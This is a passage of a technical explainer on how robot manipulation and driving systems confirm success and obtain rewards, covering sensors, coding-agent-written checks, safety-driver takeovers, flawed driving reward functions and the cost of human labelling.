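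total reward = task reward + α × progress estimated from touch

Here α is a weight, which the researchers set between 0.175 and 0.2 in most of their simulated experiments. An extra term like this, meant to guide learning towards success, is called a shaping reward. The formula can include a similar term for progress estimated from video.

On a real, inexpensive robot arm, adding the touch term raised the success rate for picking up a cube from 37% to 97%. It also raised the success rate by 45 percentage points for picking up a peg and by 10 for inserting it. To see why video was not enough, Wu and colleagues compared progress estimates from video and touch in simulated gear assembly. The video estimate stopped rising once the gripper reached the object, while the touch estimate kept rising until the task was done.

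A person labelled each recorded attempt used to train the policies as a success or a failure, and the touch model only filled in the steps between, so the jump from 37% to 97% doesn't mean that touch measured success. The model also couldn't enforce a force limit, because rescaling each recording by its largest deformation removes the absolute amount of force. The rescaling helps the model transfer between objects, and a model trained on placing boxes did help a robot learn to place cans. But each new kind of task needs its own demonstrations and model.

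Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OMNITACTUNE*, similarly split the reward between a program and a human operator. The program gives a reward if the fingertip sensor shows firm enough contact and a large penalty if the sensor deforms too far, but the operator assigns the final reward for success. Practicing with these rewards for 40 to 80 minutes raised success rates on four tasks, including inserting a charger and opening a cap, from 5–40% to 85–100%. These papers don't show that touch can replace the human judge.

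### Weight

A scale works well for tasks that move a known amount of material. It can confirm that a robot has poured 200 g of water or taken one bolt from a tray. Its reading doesn't depend on lighting or on whether the arm blocks the view, and shops and warehouses already use scales routinely. However, a scale can't identify the object, and water spilled on its platform gives the same reading as water poured into the cup.

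A force sensor in a robot's wrist can also weigh an object if the robot holds still and subtracts the weight of its gripper. Whether the measurement is accurate enough depends on how heavy the object is. An error of half a newton, which corresponds to about 50 g, would hardly matter for a robot that lifts crates. But the objects that Nakahara and colleagues used had masses from 2 g to 244 g, with a median of 32 g. For more than half of them, the error would exceed the object's weight, and the sensor's readings could not reliably show whether the gripper was holding anything.

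### Markers and cameras

Motion-capture systems use several cameras to follow markers attached to an object. *Evetac* (2023), which tested a touch sensor, used such markers to measure how far objects moved relative to the gripper during a grasp. Motion capture measures position directly, in millimetres, and laboratories often use it as the reference for judging other sensors. But the cameras need a clear view of the markers, and every relevant object must have markers attached. Miller and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that needed 19 cameras to locate an object and the fingertips of a robot hand. A factory could justify such a setup for one fixed workstation, but it is hard to imagine in a kitchen, and markers are poorly suited to food, liquids or laundry.

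Without markers, a program has to estimate positions from ordinary images, sometimes with a depth camera. This works almost anywhere, but the estimate may not be precise enough for the task. Nair and colleagues trained a model on their 50 connectors to predict where a socket was, then used a hand-written program to move the plug there and insert it. On connectors left out of the training, this succeeded in only 12 of 80 attempts. A similar hand-written program had served as the expert during data collection, when calibration supplied the exact position. Most of the failures therefore probably came from the position estimate, and a success check based on that estimate would have had the same errors.

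They had more success when they trained a model to label images directly as inserted or not inserted. On five unseen connectors, with equal numbers of successes and failures, it was right 88% of the time. The robot then practised on each of four new connectors for about 50 minutes, with these labels as its reward. Before practice it succeeded in 0 to 11 of 20 attempts, depending on the connector and the starting position, and afterwards in 15 to 20. An imperfect camera check was evidently good enough to train the robot here, although Nair and colleagues warn that false positives on a new connector would disrupt the training.

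Occlusion affects every camera-based check. The robot's hand tends to cover the object just when the robot is manipulating it. The robot can move its arm away before taking the picture, as in the bin experiments, but not if it has to keep holding the object.

### Combining sensors in a program

Each of these instruments fails in different ways, so a program that combines several can be much more reliable than any one of them. Until recently, an engineer needed much trial and error to write such a program for each task. In *ENPIRE*, a project from NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and UC Berkeley, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave this job to coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs.

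The human part is small. Someone records a few minutes of successful and failed attempts, labels them, and sets three targets:

- Precision: the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded.
- Recall: the share of real successes that the check accepts, which is 1 minus the false negative rate.
- Latency: the time the check takes to give a verdict.

The agent then writes a check, runs it on the recordings, studies the mistakes and tries again. In the zip-tie task, Xiao and colleagues set aside some labelled images for evaluation. The agent could look at the failures on these images but could not train on them or change how the score was calculated. The finished check is fixed, so the agents that later improve the policy cannot rewrite their own reward.

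Precision depends on how often the robot succeeds, as the drawer example showed, so a forecaster should check what share of the recorded attempts succeeded.

One of the tasks was to put pins into holes 4 mm across, with a reward of 1 if the pin was fully inserted and stayed in place. The agent checked for success using the camera's view of whether the pin tip lined up with the hole, joint readings of how far down the gripper had moved, and the force the motors registered. These signals could correct one another. A pin resting beside the hole may look aligned from above, but the joint readings would show that the gripper is too high. If the gripper has dropped its pin, it may still reach the right depth, but the motors would register no resistance.

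Another check had to decide whether a zip tie was fastened, meaning that the strap passed through the head. From one angle, a strap lying behind the head can look as if it goes through. The agent's program therefore found the strap and the head in images from two cameras and required both views to agree. If each view had a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 5%, and their errors were independent, the combined rates would be:

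false positive rate = 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

false negative rate = 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 10%

The second camera removes most of the false positives but produces more false negatives. In practice the gain would be smaller, since bad lighting or a weakness in the image model can cause errors in both views at once.

The zip-tie check also had to return a result within 150 milliseconds, which the agent achieved by compiling the image model into a faster form. The robots' policies output a new action 30 times a second, so a check that takes the full 150 milliseconds returns its result after four or five actions, which is soon enough to end an episode promptly.

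With checks like these, the agents developed policies that Xiao and colleagues report as 99% successful on tasks including organising pins, cutting a zip tie and Push-T, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a marked position. However, an episode counted as a success if the robot completed the task with up to eight retries. If a robot had eight independent tries, it would need to succeed in only about 44% of them to finish 99% of its episodes:

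1 − (1 − 0.44)⁸ ≈ 0.99

The retries were not independent, because the robot could detect what had gone wrong and adjust. Xiao and colleagues argue, fairly, that a useful robot needs this kind of recovery. But the 99% isn't comparable to a first-attempt success rate, such as the 96% in Google's grasping experiment.

Retries also make false positives more damaging. Suppose a check has a false positive rate of 5% and an episode ends as soon as the check accepts a try. A robot that fails all eight tries would still get a reward in 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%, of its episodes. A check for this kind of task therefore needs a much lower false positive rate than one that runs only once, at the end of the episode.

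Push-T shows that a working check is not enough for learning. Xiao and colleagues asked three coding agents, running GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, to write control programs for the task. All three solved it in simulation, but two failed on the real robot. The researchers attribute the failures to real-world variation in friction, the robot's response and the block's movement from one trial to the next. Measuring the block's position was comparatively easy, although the arm often hid the block from the overhead camera and the system needed a special command to move the arm out of view. In later experiments, which also gave the agents more freedom to choose their methods, eight robots working in parallel reached the target score on Push-T in about two hours, compared with five hours for one robot.

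### Which tasks these instruments cover

| Task | What sensors can confirm | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a powered cable | The connection, from its own signal | Whether the plug will stay in |
| Inserting a pin or an unpowered connector | Alignment, depth and force together | Damage to the part |
| Picking up an object | That the hand is holding something | Which object it is, and whether it is intact |
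| Opening a drawer or door | Distance or angle, from an encoder | Any drawer or door without an encoder |
| Pouring or dispensing | The amount, from a scale | Spills |
| Putting an object in a given place | Its position, to within the camera's error | Objects that the arm or other objects hide |
| Folding clothes | The outline, from a camera | Wrinkles and neatness |
| Wiping a table | Visible stains | Germs, streaks and smell |

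The tasks in the upper half of the table involve rigid objects and outcomes that depend on one or two quantities. A team with a few weeks and an ordinary budget can probably build a check for these tasks with low error rates, and coding agents are reducing the work. For tasks further down the table, sensors still provide measurements, but these cover less of what people want.

The forecast also depends on whether the sensors are on the robot or in its surroundings. Joint encoders, motor torque, fingertip sensors and wrist cameras travel with the robot, while a test circuit, a scale, a drawer encoder or a motion-capture system has to be installed again at each new location. This is hardly an obstacle in a factory, where one station may repeat the same task for years. A household robot would meet thousands of objects without sensors, so it would have to rely mostly on its own. Onboard sensors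 can already confirm a grasp with an error of about 2%, at least for one hand in one laboratory, but they provide much less information once the robot lets go of the object.

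## Sensors that can confirm success in navigation and driving

A robot has to estimate its own position to steer, so if its task is only to reach a destination, it already carries the main instrument needed to check that it has arrived. This often makes the check inexpensive. Judging whether it drove well on the way is much harder, and researchers have tried sensors, safety drivers and hand-written formulas for this.

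### How precisely a robot knows where it is

An ordinary satellite receiver is typically accurate to a few metres under an open sky. A receiver that also gets corrections from a base station at a known location can be accurate to a few centimetres. Both need a clear view of the sky, so neither works well indoors. Between tall buildings the signals bounce off walls, and the error can grow to tens of metres. The error can also stay in the same direction for a while, so averaging a few seconds of readings may not remove it.

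Whether an error matters depends on the size of the target. Suppose the error across the robot's path is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 m, and a program gives a reward if the measured position is inside the target.

| Where the robot really is | How often the program accepts |
|---|---|
| At the centre of an arrival zone 20 m wide | 99.9% |
| 1 m outside that zone | 37% |
| 5 m outside that zone | 5% |
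| In the middle of a doorway 0.5 m wide | 7% |
| 2 m to the side of that doorway, facing the wall | 5% |

For the arrival zone, the check makes serious mistakes only near the edge. For the doorway it is almost useless, because it accepts a robot facing the wall nearly as often as one standing in the opening. Centimetre-level positioning would solve the problem, but satellite signals tend to be poor near doorways.

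Success conditions from simulators can hide this difficulty. *CORAL* (Saleem and Kim, 2026) counts a simulated car as having arrived if it comes within 3 m of the last point on its route. If the check used the satellite receiver above instead of the simulator's privileged state, and the receiver's error were the same in both horizontal directions, the check would reject 61% of cars that stopped exactly on the point.

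Indoors, a robot can estimate its position by comparing laser distance measurements (lidar) or camera images with a stored map. The estimate is often accurate to around 10 cm if the surroundings match the map, but a long blank corridor looks the same throughout, and a crowd can hide the walls. *BADGR* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020), a paper on a navigation system for a small wheeled robot, notes that map-based methods get worse in scenes with little visual texture.

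A robot can also track its position by counting the turns of its wheels, which is called odometry. This works anywhere, but the errors add up. A robot whose heading is off by one degree ends up 1.7 m to the side after 100 m, and a slipping wheel counts distance that the robot never covered. Stachowicz, Bhorkar and colleagues (2023), in *FastRLAP*, ruled out wheel odometry for a model rally car because its wheels slipped so much. Indoors they used a tracking camera, which they pointed upwards so that collisions would disturb it less. Outdoors, where the camera performed poorly, they used a satellite receiver. These rough estimates were good enough because the car only had to reach a few widely spaced checkpoints.

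### Collisions, speed, time and energy

Wheel sensors measure speed, a clock measures the time to the goal, and a battery meter measures energy use. All three are cheap and accurate, but their measurements make poor rewards on their own. For example, a robot rewarded only for reaching the goal quickly may drive across a flower bed, and one rewarded only for saving energy would do best by staying parked.

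A bumper switch detects contact directly, but only on the parts of the robot that the bumper covers. An accelerometer detects the jolt of a collision, but it can miss a gentle bump against a person. If its threshold is too low, it may also register hard braking or a pothole as a crash.

In *BADGR*, Kahn and colleagues used two collision detectors. Around buildings, where a real crash could damage property, the robot counted a collision whenever its lidar detected an obstacle close by. Off-road, the lidar registered grass as an obstacle, so the robot used motion sensors instead and counted a collision when its movement suddenly dropped. The same sensors measured how bumpy the ground was. The robot labelled 42 hours of its own driving and learned to predict which movements would lead to collisions or bumps. In a test around buildings, it reached the goal in all 25 runs. A conventional lidar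 program also reached the goal every time, but its ride was rougher because it did not favour the paved paths.

Stachowicz and colleagues put similar measurements straight into a reward:

reward = speed towards the next checkpoint − penalty if stuck − penalty if the sideways acceleration passes a limit

The car counted as stuck if it moved less than half a metre in three seconds, and a program reversed it a short way so that practice could continue. On a small indoor course, the best lap fell to 10.9 seconds, from 17 seconds in the slow demonstration a person gave at the start. A person driving with the view from the car's camera took 11.1 seconds, and a person driving while watching the car from outside took 7.3. Nobody had to intervene during training.

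Both systems learned from real collisions, which is acceptable for a 17 kg robot or a toy-sized car. Kahn and colleagues state that their method assumes such collisions are acceptable, and they tested it only in places without moving people or cars.

### A safety driver as the sensor

A full-sized car can't learn by crashing, but it usually has a safety driver who takes over before a crash. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) used these takeovers as the reward signal in what they describe as the first use of deep reinforcement learning on a real car.

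The car was a Renault Twizy, an electric two-seater, with a single camera on its roof. Its task was to follow its lane along 250 m of private road. At every step the reward was the car's forward speed, and the episode ended when the safety driver touched the wheel or pedals or pressed the emergency stop. It also ended if the car went faster than 10 km/h. Speed added up over time is distance, so apart from discounting:

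total reward = distance driven before the safety driver takes over

The system needed no map or lane detector. After each takeover, the safety driver steered back to the middle of the lane, which took about 10 seconds, while the computer spent about 25 seconds updating the policy. If an episode had ended for an unrelated reason, such as another driver wanting to use the road, the safety driver could delete it and restore the earlier policy. The reward therefore depended on both the takeover and the safety driver's judgement about why the episode had ended.

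| Policy | Training | Metres per takeover in the test | Takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random movements | None | 7.35 | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | None | 22.7 | 11 |
| Learned from raw camera images | 35 episodes, 299 m, 37 minutes | 143.2 | 1 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 episodes, 196 m, 15 minutes | None needed | 0 |

The best policy drove less than the length of the road during all its training. This is impressive for such a simple signal, but the test was very short, and Kendall and colleagues report only the best result for each method. A car that needed help every 83 m on average would have about a 5% chance of driving 250 m without help.

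Takeovers provide a weaker signal as the car improves because they become rarer. A car that needs a takeover every 23 m will have about 11 on one trip down the road, while a car that needs one every 10 km will have one in 40 trips. The reward also doesn't measure whether the car reaches its destination, and it can favour avoiding difficult turns.

### From one road to pavements and corridors

*LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) applied the idea to a robot that drives on pavements. A person followed it with a remote control and took over when it hit something, drove into the street or turned into a driveway, or was about to. The person took over 1,926 times in 17.4 km, or about once every 9 m. A neural network learned to use a camera image and a series of possible steering movements to predict how likely a takeover was at each step. The robot then chose the movements with the lowest predicted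 chance of a takeover.

On 2.3 km of new pavement, the robot drove an average of 87.5 m between takeovers, compared with 13.4 m for a policy that imitated the recorded driving and 2.0 m for a version of Kendall and colleagues' method. The last comparison is somewhat unfair because Kendall and colleagues had not released their code, and their method was designed to learn from its own practice rather than from a fixed set of recordings. In a separate test, further training on data from a 1.3 km stretch raised the distance between takeovers on that stretch from 101 m to 218 m.

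More recent work also uses what the person does after taking over. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, trained a wheeled delivery robot and a four-legged robot without writing any reward function. The algorithm learns a value for each action in each situation, using three targets:

value of the person's action → +1

value of the action the person overrode → −1

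value of any action → γ × value of the best action at the next step

The third target carries these values back to earlier steps, so the algorithm also learns from periods when the person did not intervene. The delivery robot needed about seven minutes of supervised driving to learn to move along a corridor 2.5 m wide. In 20 trials of each test, it avoided fixed obstacles 85% of the time and a walking person 90% of the time, and it always stopped when somebody suddenly stepped in front of it. A policy that imitated a similar amount of human driving scored 50%, 45% and 60% on the same three tests.

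Takeovers on pavements are still frequent enough to learn from. In *SidewalkBench* (2026), a simulated test of pavement navigation, the best model failed 0.68 times per 100 m. At that rate, a typical 2 km food delivery would need 13.6 takeovers. A delivery company would therefore collect this signal as a by-product of its deliveries, though it would have to pay the people who take over.

### What a takeover measures

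A takeover reflects what somebody expected to happen, whereas a collision sensor records something that did happen. The takeover usually prevents anyone from finding out whether that person was right. *Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) analysed 183 takeovers over 14,292 km in Las Vegas, where people steered the cars over a video link while a safety driver sat inside. Even with video of every case, Hans and Adamy could not say whether each takeover had been necessary.

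Suppose a trip contains ten worrying moments. In six of them the chance of an accident without a takeover is 10%, in three it is 40%, and in one it is 90%. A cautious safety driver who takes over whenever the chance exceeds 5% does so ten times, while a relaxed one who waits until it exceeds 50% does so once. The car drives identically on both trips, but judged by takeovers it looks ten times worse with the cautious driver. If that driver gradually comes to trust the car and waits as long as the relaxed one, the car will appear to have improved tenfold even though its driving hasn't changed.

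Real data can rarely separate a remote driver's improvement from the safety driver's growing confidence in the trainee. Hans and Adamy found that takeovers fell steeply over a remote driver's first 400 km and then levelled off. They attribute this to learning, which is plausible, but some of the fall could have come from safety drivers' growing confidence, which the study did not measure.

Bias in safety drivers' takeovers matters most for training when it depends on how the car drives. A policy can then earn more reward by driving in a way that looks calm to the safety driver, whether or not it is safer. Written rules for when to take over should help, and *LaND* gives three fairly concrete reasons for doing so. It would also help if safety drivers didn't know which version of the policy they were supervising.

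The person's driving after a takeover may also be imperfect, though Peng and colleagues treat it as optimal. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), which covers robot manipulation, instead assumes that people's corrections are reliable in some situations and that a trained policy can outperform them in others.

### Rewards that prefer a crash

Most researchers who train driving policies instead write a formula that adds up terms such as progress, collisions and lane position. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that did some version of this, including Kendall and colleagues', and examined ten in detail. They propose eight checks for flaws in a reward, most of which can be done without a trained policy.

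Knox and colleagues tested reward functions by comparing the total reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the total for a car that never leaves its parking space. Almost everyone would prefer the parked car, but the crash scored higher under seven of the nine reward functions for which the researchers could calculate both totals.

The mistake is easy to make. Take an invented reward that gives one point per metre of progress and subtracts 100 points for a crash. On a 1 km trip:

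staying parked = 0

crashing halfway = 500 − 100 = 400

Raising the penalty to 10,000 points puts the two in the right order, since the crash now scores −9,500. But the next check asks how much risk the reward would accept. It looks for the probability p of a safe arrival at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

0 = p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × (−9,500)

This gives p ≈ 0.905, so the reward favours driving as long as the car crashes on fewer than about 9.5% of its trips. That limit is one crash per 10 km, which is terrible. In general, if the car earns one point per metre, a crash penalty worth 10 km of progress still favours driving at any crash rate below one per 10 km. The penalty would have to be enormous to require the crash rate of a careful human driver.

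Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the nine published rewards and compared the results with American crash statistics. Even the strictest reward allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply, but the others were meant for driving.

A reasonable argument for small crash penalties is that an untrained policy crashes often, so large penalties may teach it to do nothing. Knox and colleagues reply that researchers can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the policy improves.

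A driving policy can still reach its destination reliably while running red lights. In Saleem and Kim's simulator, which contained no other traffic, the fully trained policy ran 347 of the 986 red lights it met, despite a penalty for doing so. In the town where it had trained, it ran 71 of 176 but reached its destination in 99% of episodes. The published reward settings may explain why. In the last stage of training, finishing a 100 m route added 1,040 points, a crash subtracted 60 and running a red light subtracted 8. The discount factor was 0.99 per step, with 20 steps a second, so waiting ten seconds at a light cut the present value of the finishing reward by 87%. Stopping correctly also earned some reward, but apparently not enough to make the policy stop reliably.

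### Near misses, comfort and courtesy

A near miss leaves no physical trace, so someone has to define it, usually by distance and closing speed. A car 10 metres from a cyclist and closing at 5 metres per second will hit the cyclist in two seconds unless one of them changes speed or direction. But a car approaching a queue of traffic can have the same distance and closing speed just before its driver brakes as usual. Whether it was a near miss depends on what each person had noticed and intended to do, which the car's sensors can't measure.

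Comfort has measurable parts, such as acceleration and how abruptly it changes. These measurements would miss an example from Knox and colleagues, in which a driver brakes later than the passenger would like and the passenger briefly wonders whether the driver has noticed the car ahead, though the stop may be safe. Passenger ratings would capture some of this, but people answer surveys unreliably and would soon tire of rating every trip. Knox and colleagues suggest checking whether passengers use the service again, which is a more reliable measure but takes much longer to obtain.

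Courtesy is even harder to measure, because the people it affects are outside the vehicle. A delivery robot that waits on a dropped kerb hasn't hit anything or exceeded a time limit, but a wheelchair user may have to go round it. Nobody presses a button to report this, and what counts as rude varies from city to city.

Even measuring progress requires a judgement about what people want. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi service that always drops passengers halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both cover the same average share of the route, but most commuters would much prefer the second. Knox and colleagues suggest measuring such different outcomes in money, as governments already do when they put a price on reducing the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life. Using money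 would make the weight given to each outcome less arbitrary, but someone would still have to measure the outcomes.

### Why crashes are too rare to train on

Crashes are easy to recognise, but good drivers rarely have them. A fleet of 100 cars that each drive 500 km a day, with one serious crash per million kilometres driven, would have one crash every 20 days on average. Measuring the fleet's crash rate to within about 20% would take roughly 96 crashes, or more than five years of driving. Engineers would replace the driving policy many times in that period.

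Training on crashes is even harder than measuring the crash rate, because the algorithm must also identify which of the millions of decisions before a crash contributed to it. Safer cars make the problem worse, since halving the crash rate doubles the time the same measurement takes.

Developers therefore have to train on events that are more common than crashes, such as takeovers, hard braking or close approaches, or create crashes in a simulator. Real crashes can still help them choose among these substitutes. A company could spend several years learning which kinds of hard braking tend to precede crashes, then use that to train many policies. But the relationship may change once a policy learns to avoid hard braking itself, and the company would need data from more crashes to find out.

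## People as the source of the reward

When no instrument measures the outcome, a team can ask a person to watch the robot and judge the result. Several of the best-known robot learning systems since 2024 got some or all of their reward this way. Safety drivers do something similar when they take over from a self-driving car. In manipulation, people provide the reward in four main ways.

### Four ways to give a verdict

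The simplest way for a person to give a robot its reward is to press a key. In *RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025), a person watched the robot and pressed a key when it finished the task, which gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode. If nobody pressed the key before the time limit, the reward was 0. This method gives the result immediately, but someone has to watch every attempt as it happens.

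People can also label finished episodes. If they work from recordings, they can pause, rewind and switch cameras, and two people can judge the same attempt separately. Labeling afterwards suits methods that train in batches, such as the one in *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). Their robots collected several hundred episodes, each labeled a success or failure, before the team retrained the policy.

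A third option is to show a person two attempts and ask which is better. This helps when success is a matter of degree, as with a neat fold. The usual method gives each attempt a score s and adjusts the scores to fit people's choices:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

If attempt A scores one point more than attempt B, people should choose A about 73% of the time. Amin and colleagues mention an earlier project that used human preferences to improve a robot's pick-and-place skills. However, comparisons don't establish whether either attempt succeeded, because a person can prefer one attempt even when the robot dropped the cup in both.

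Finally, a person can correct the robot mid-task. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, a system in which the operator takes over with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves the arm in three dimensions, and then hands control back. *ReF-HIL* (2026) still uses the same device. A correction implies that the person's movement was better than the robot's, but training methods differ in how they use it. Amin and colleagues mark every corrected movement as good. Luo and colleagues add corrections to the training data and let the success reward determine their value. They also warn against long corrections that carry the robot all the way to success, because the algorithm then overestimates how promising the earlier situations were.

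### What decided success in four systems

HIL-SERL, a human-in-the-loop method, gets most of its rewards from a trained classifier. For each task, an operator steered the robot through successes and failures and clicked a button at each success. This typically produced 200 images labelled as successes and 1,000 labelled as failures in about five minutes. A neural network trained on these images then decided whether the robot had succeeded. Its accuracy ranged from 95% to 99% across tasks. A classifier that rejected every image would score 83% on a set with the same mixture. The researchers added examples of the classifier's mistakes to the training data where necessary.

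In the exception, the robot used a whip to knock one block out of a Jenga tower, and a person labelled every episode. The published settings imply about 500 two-second episodes in 1.25 hours, or one label every nine seconds.

The policies took between 1 and 2.5 hours to train, except for one that fitted a timing belt, which took six. Each succeeded in all 100 of its test trials, while policies that imitated people averaged 49.7%. Without the corrections, but with ten times as many demonstrations, success fell to 48% for inserting a memory card and to zero for assembling a car dashboard, though it stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan.

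In seven of the eight tasks in RL-100, including folding towels, pouring and juicing oranges, a person judged success and pressed a key to record it. In the eighth, a version of Push-T, the reward came from the block's measured position. The robots practised for about 97 hours, and people judged about 6,200 of the roughly 7,800 practice episodes. Average success rose from 68% for the better of two imitation methods to 100%, with no failures in 1,000 test trials. But most combinations of task and policy had only 50 trials, and 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

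Amin and colleagues, at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, applied a training method called Recap to a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large policy that takes in images and an instruction and outputs movements. Human labels determined the reward, which was −1 for every step, 0 at the end of a success and a large negative number at the end of a failure. A second network learned to predict the total reward still to come, which for a success is minus the number of steps left. Comparing its predictions one second (50 steps) apart shows whether the movement in between helped:

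advantage = reward over 50 steps + prediction afterwards − prediction before

If the network predicts 1,000 more steps and then, one second and 50 steps later, predicts only 900, the advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50. The policy trains on all the movements, each tagged as high or low advantage, and is given the "high" tag when the robot is in use. This method turns one yes-or-no label per episode into a judgement of every second of movement.

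Amin and colleagues collected 414 espresso-making episodes without corrections and 429 with them. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they collected 300 episodes in each of two rounds, all without corrections. They don't report training hours, but the espresso episodes took at most 47 hours in total if each lasted no longer than the 200 seconds allowed in tests. Final success rates were above 90% on every task except folding a wide variety of laundry, where failures fell by about half.

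Amin and colleagues state that Recap relies on human labelling for its reward, but some accounts misreport this. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, describes a vision-language model labelling Recap's episodes. A forecaster who trusted the review would take Recap as evidence that a model can already judge laundry well enough for a robot to train on its judgments.

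Physical Intelligence's later method, RLT, improves only the hardest few seconds of a task. In Xu, Springenberg and colleagues' *RL Token* (2026), a person decided when the learning part of the policy took control, could correct it, and labelled each episode as a success or failure. Training took 400 to 1,000 episodes per task, which amounted to between 15 minutes and five hours of robot data. On the hardest task, driving a small screw, success rose from 20% to 65%.

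| System | What decided success in training | Practice per task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | A trained image classifier, or a person for Jenga | 1 to 6 hours | 100% on every task |
| RL-100 | A person with a key, or the block's position for Push-T | 4.5 to 23 hours | 100% on every task |
| Recap | People labelling episodes | 600 to 1,920 episodes | Over 90% on all but varied laundry |
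| RLT | A person labelling episodes | 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data | 20% to 65% on the screw task |

The tasks differ too much to rank the methods by the last column. In Recap and RLT, people also scored the final tests. If they overlook some kind of failure, the robot can learn to fail that way and still get a high published success rate.

### When a human label is ground truth

A human label is as good as ground truth when the person can see everything in the success condition and doesn't have to make a subjective judgment. The Jenga task is an example, since anyone can see whether the block is out and the tower is standing.

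A memory card is harder to judge, because a partly inserted card can look almost fully inserted. Luo and colleagues ran all their motherboard policies in sequence and showed that the computer then started up. This is much better evidence than a glance, but starting a computer after each of several hundred practice attempts would be slow. It makes more sense to test a sample of attempts to find out how often the labels are wrong.

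How accurately people can judge a task also depends on the camera view. Xu and colleagues note that in the screw task, the important visual cues appear mainly in the wrist camera of the opposite arm. Someone labelling a recording from another camera could easily miss a badly seated screw, while a person beside the robot could lean in or try to turn it. That person could also tug a cable or lift a folded shirt to get information that no recording contains. But even close inspection doesn't reveal invisible properties, so if people rewarded a cleaning robot, the reward would contain the same errors that Snyder and colleagues found when people inspected hospital surfaces by eye.

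Labels also depend on the instructions labellers receive. In one of Amin and colleagues' experiments, a folded T-shirt counted as a success only if its collar was centred and facing up. The initial policy often failed this test, but after two rounds of training it passed 97% of the time. People can therefore train a robot to meet a fairly strict standard, as long as the standard is written down.

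### Agreement and blinded labelling

A cheap way to test whether people can judge a task reliably is to have two of them label the same attempts separately. Neither Amin and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues report how often their labellers agreed. In Recap's tests, raters judged several aspects of quality, and the team combined their ratings into one success label. This probably improves consistency, because each question is narrower. Liu and colleagues evidently expected raters to disagree about how neatly clothes were folded, since they recorded a score only if the raters agreed.

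The percentage of agreement can be misleading by itself. Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time, and two labellers ignore the video and accept 90% of attempts at random. They will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two real labellers agree on 90% of this policy's attempts, and each accepts 90% of them, kappa is only 0.44. If a policy succeeds half the time and each labeller accepts half of its attempts, the same 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.80.

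Agreement also gives a rough estimate of accuracy. If two labellers are each wrong about a share e of attempts, independently of each other, they disagree on 2e(1 − e) of them, so 90% agreement implies that each is wrong about 5% of the time. Low agreement is a clear warning, but high agreement still needs checking against a physical test because the labellers' errors may not be independent. If the robot's hand blocks the camera, for example, both may make the same wrong guess.

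Labellers may also be biased towards a policy they want to succeed. Suppose two policies each produce 60 clear successes, 20 clear failures and 20 doubtful cases. A labeller who knows which policy is new, and hopes it is better, might count 15 of the new policy's doubtful cases as successes but only 5 of the old policy's. The new policy then scores 75% and the old one 65%, although they performed equally well.

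Blinded labelling prevents this by hiding which policy made each attempt. The team removes names and dates from the recordings and shuffles old and new attempts together. Showing some recordings twice lets the team check whether a labeller is consistent and whether the standard drifts over time. Blinding is harder when a person labels attempts live by pressing a key, but a program can choose the policy for each test at random without telling that person.

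### What labelling costs

Suppose a project needs labels for 10,000 episodes and each takes 10 seconds:

10,000 × 10 seconds = 100,000 seconds ≈ 28 hours

This is less than a week's work for one person. The robots in RL-100 averaged 45 seconds per practice episode. At that rate, 10,000 episodes would take about 125 hours.

| Work for 10,000 episodes | Hours | Cost at $30 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One person labels recordings, 10 seconds each | 28 | $830 |
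| Two people label every recording | 56 | $1,670 |
| Someone resets the scene, 20 seconds each | 56 | $1,670 |
| Someone stays with one robot throughout its practice | 125 | $3,750 |

The hourly wage and the 20-second reset are assumptions, but the ordering should hold for many tasks. If a person has to stand by the robot anyway to reset it, having them press a key to record the verdict adds almost no cost, so automating the verdict saves little money without also automating the reset. For short tasks, resets can take up most of the session. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports that learning to insert an Ethernet connector took two hours, including 15 minutes of robot data, with the rest spent on resets and other overhead.

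Ten seconds is enough to label an attempt only if the final state shows whether it succeeded. An espresso attempt fails if the robot spills coffee or drops a part along the way, so the labeller has to watch the whole recording. At four times normal speed, a 200-second attempt takes 50 seconds to check, and 10,000 such attempts take 139 hours.

Zhang and Anwar's argument that human labelling cannot keep pace with real environments is weak for a single factory task but much stronger for a large fleet. If 100,000 household robots each made 50 attempts a day, labelling every attempt at 10 seconds apiece would take about 1,700 people working eight-hour days. Labelling 1% would take about 17 people. A company could afford that, but it would need another way to score the other 99%, such as a reward model trained on the human labels.

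### Attempts to reduce the human share

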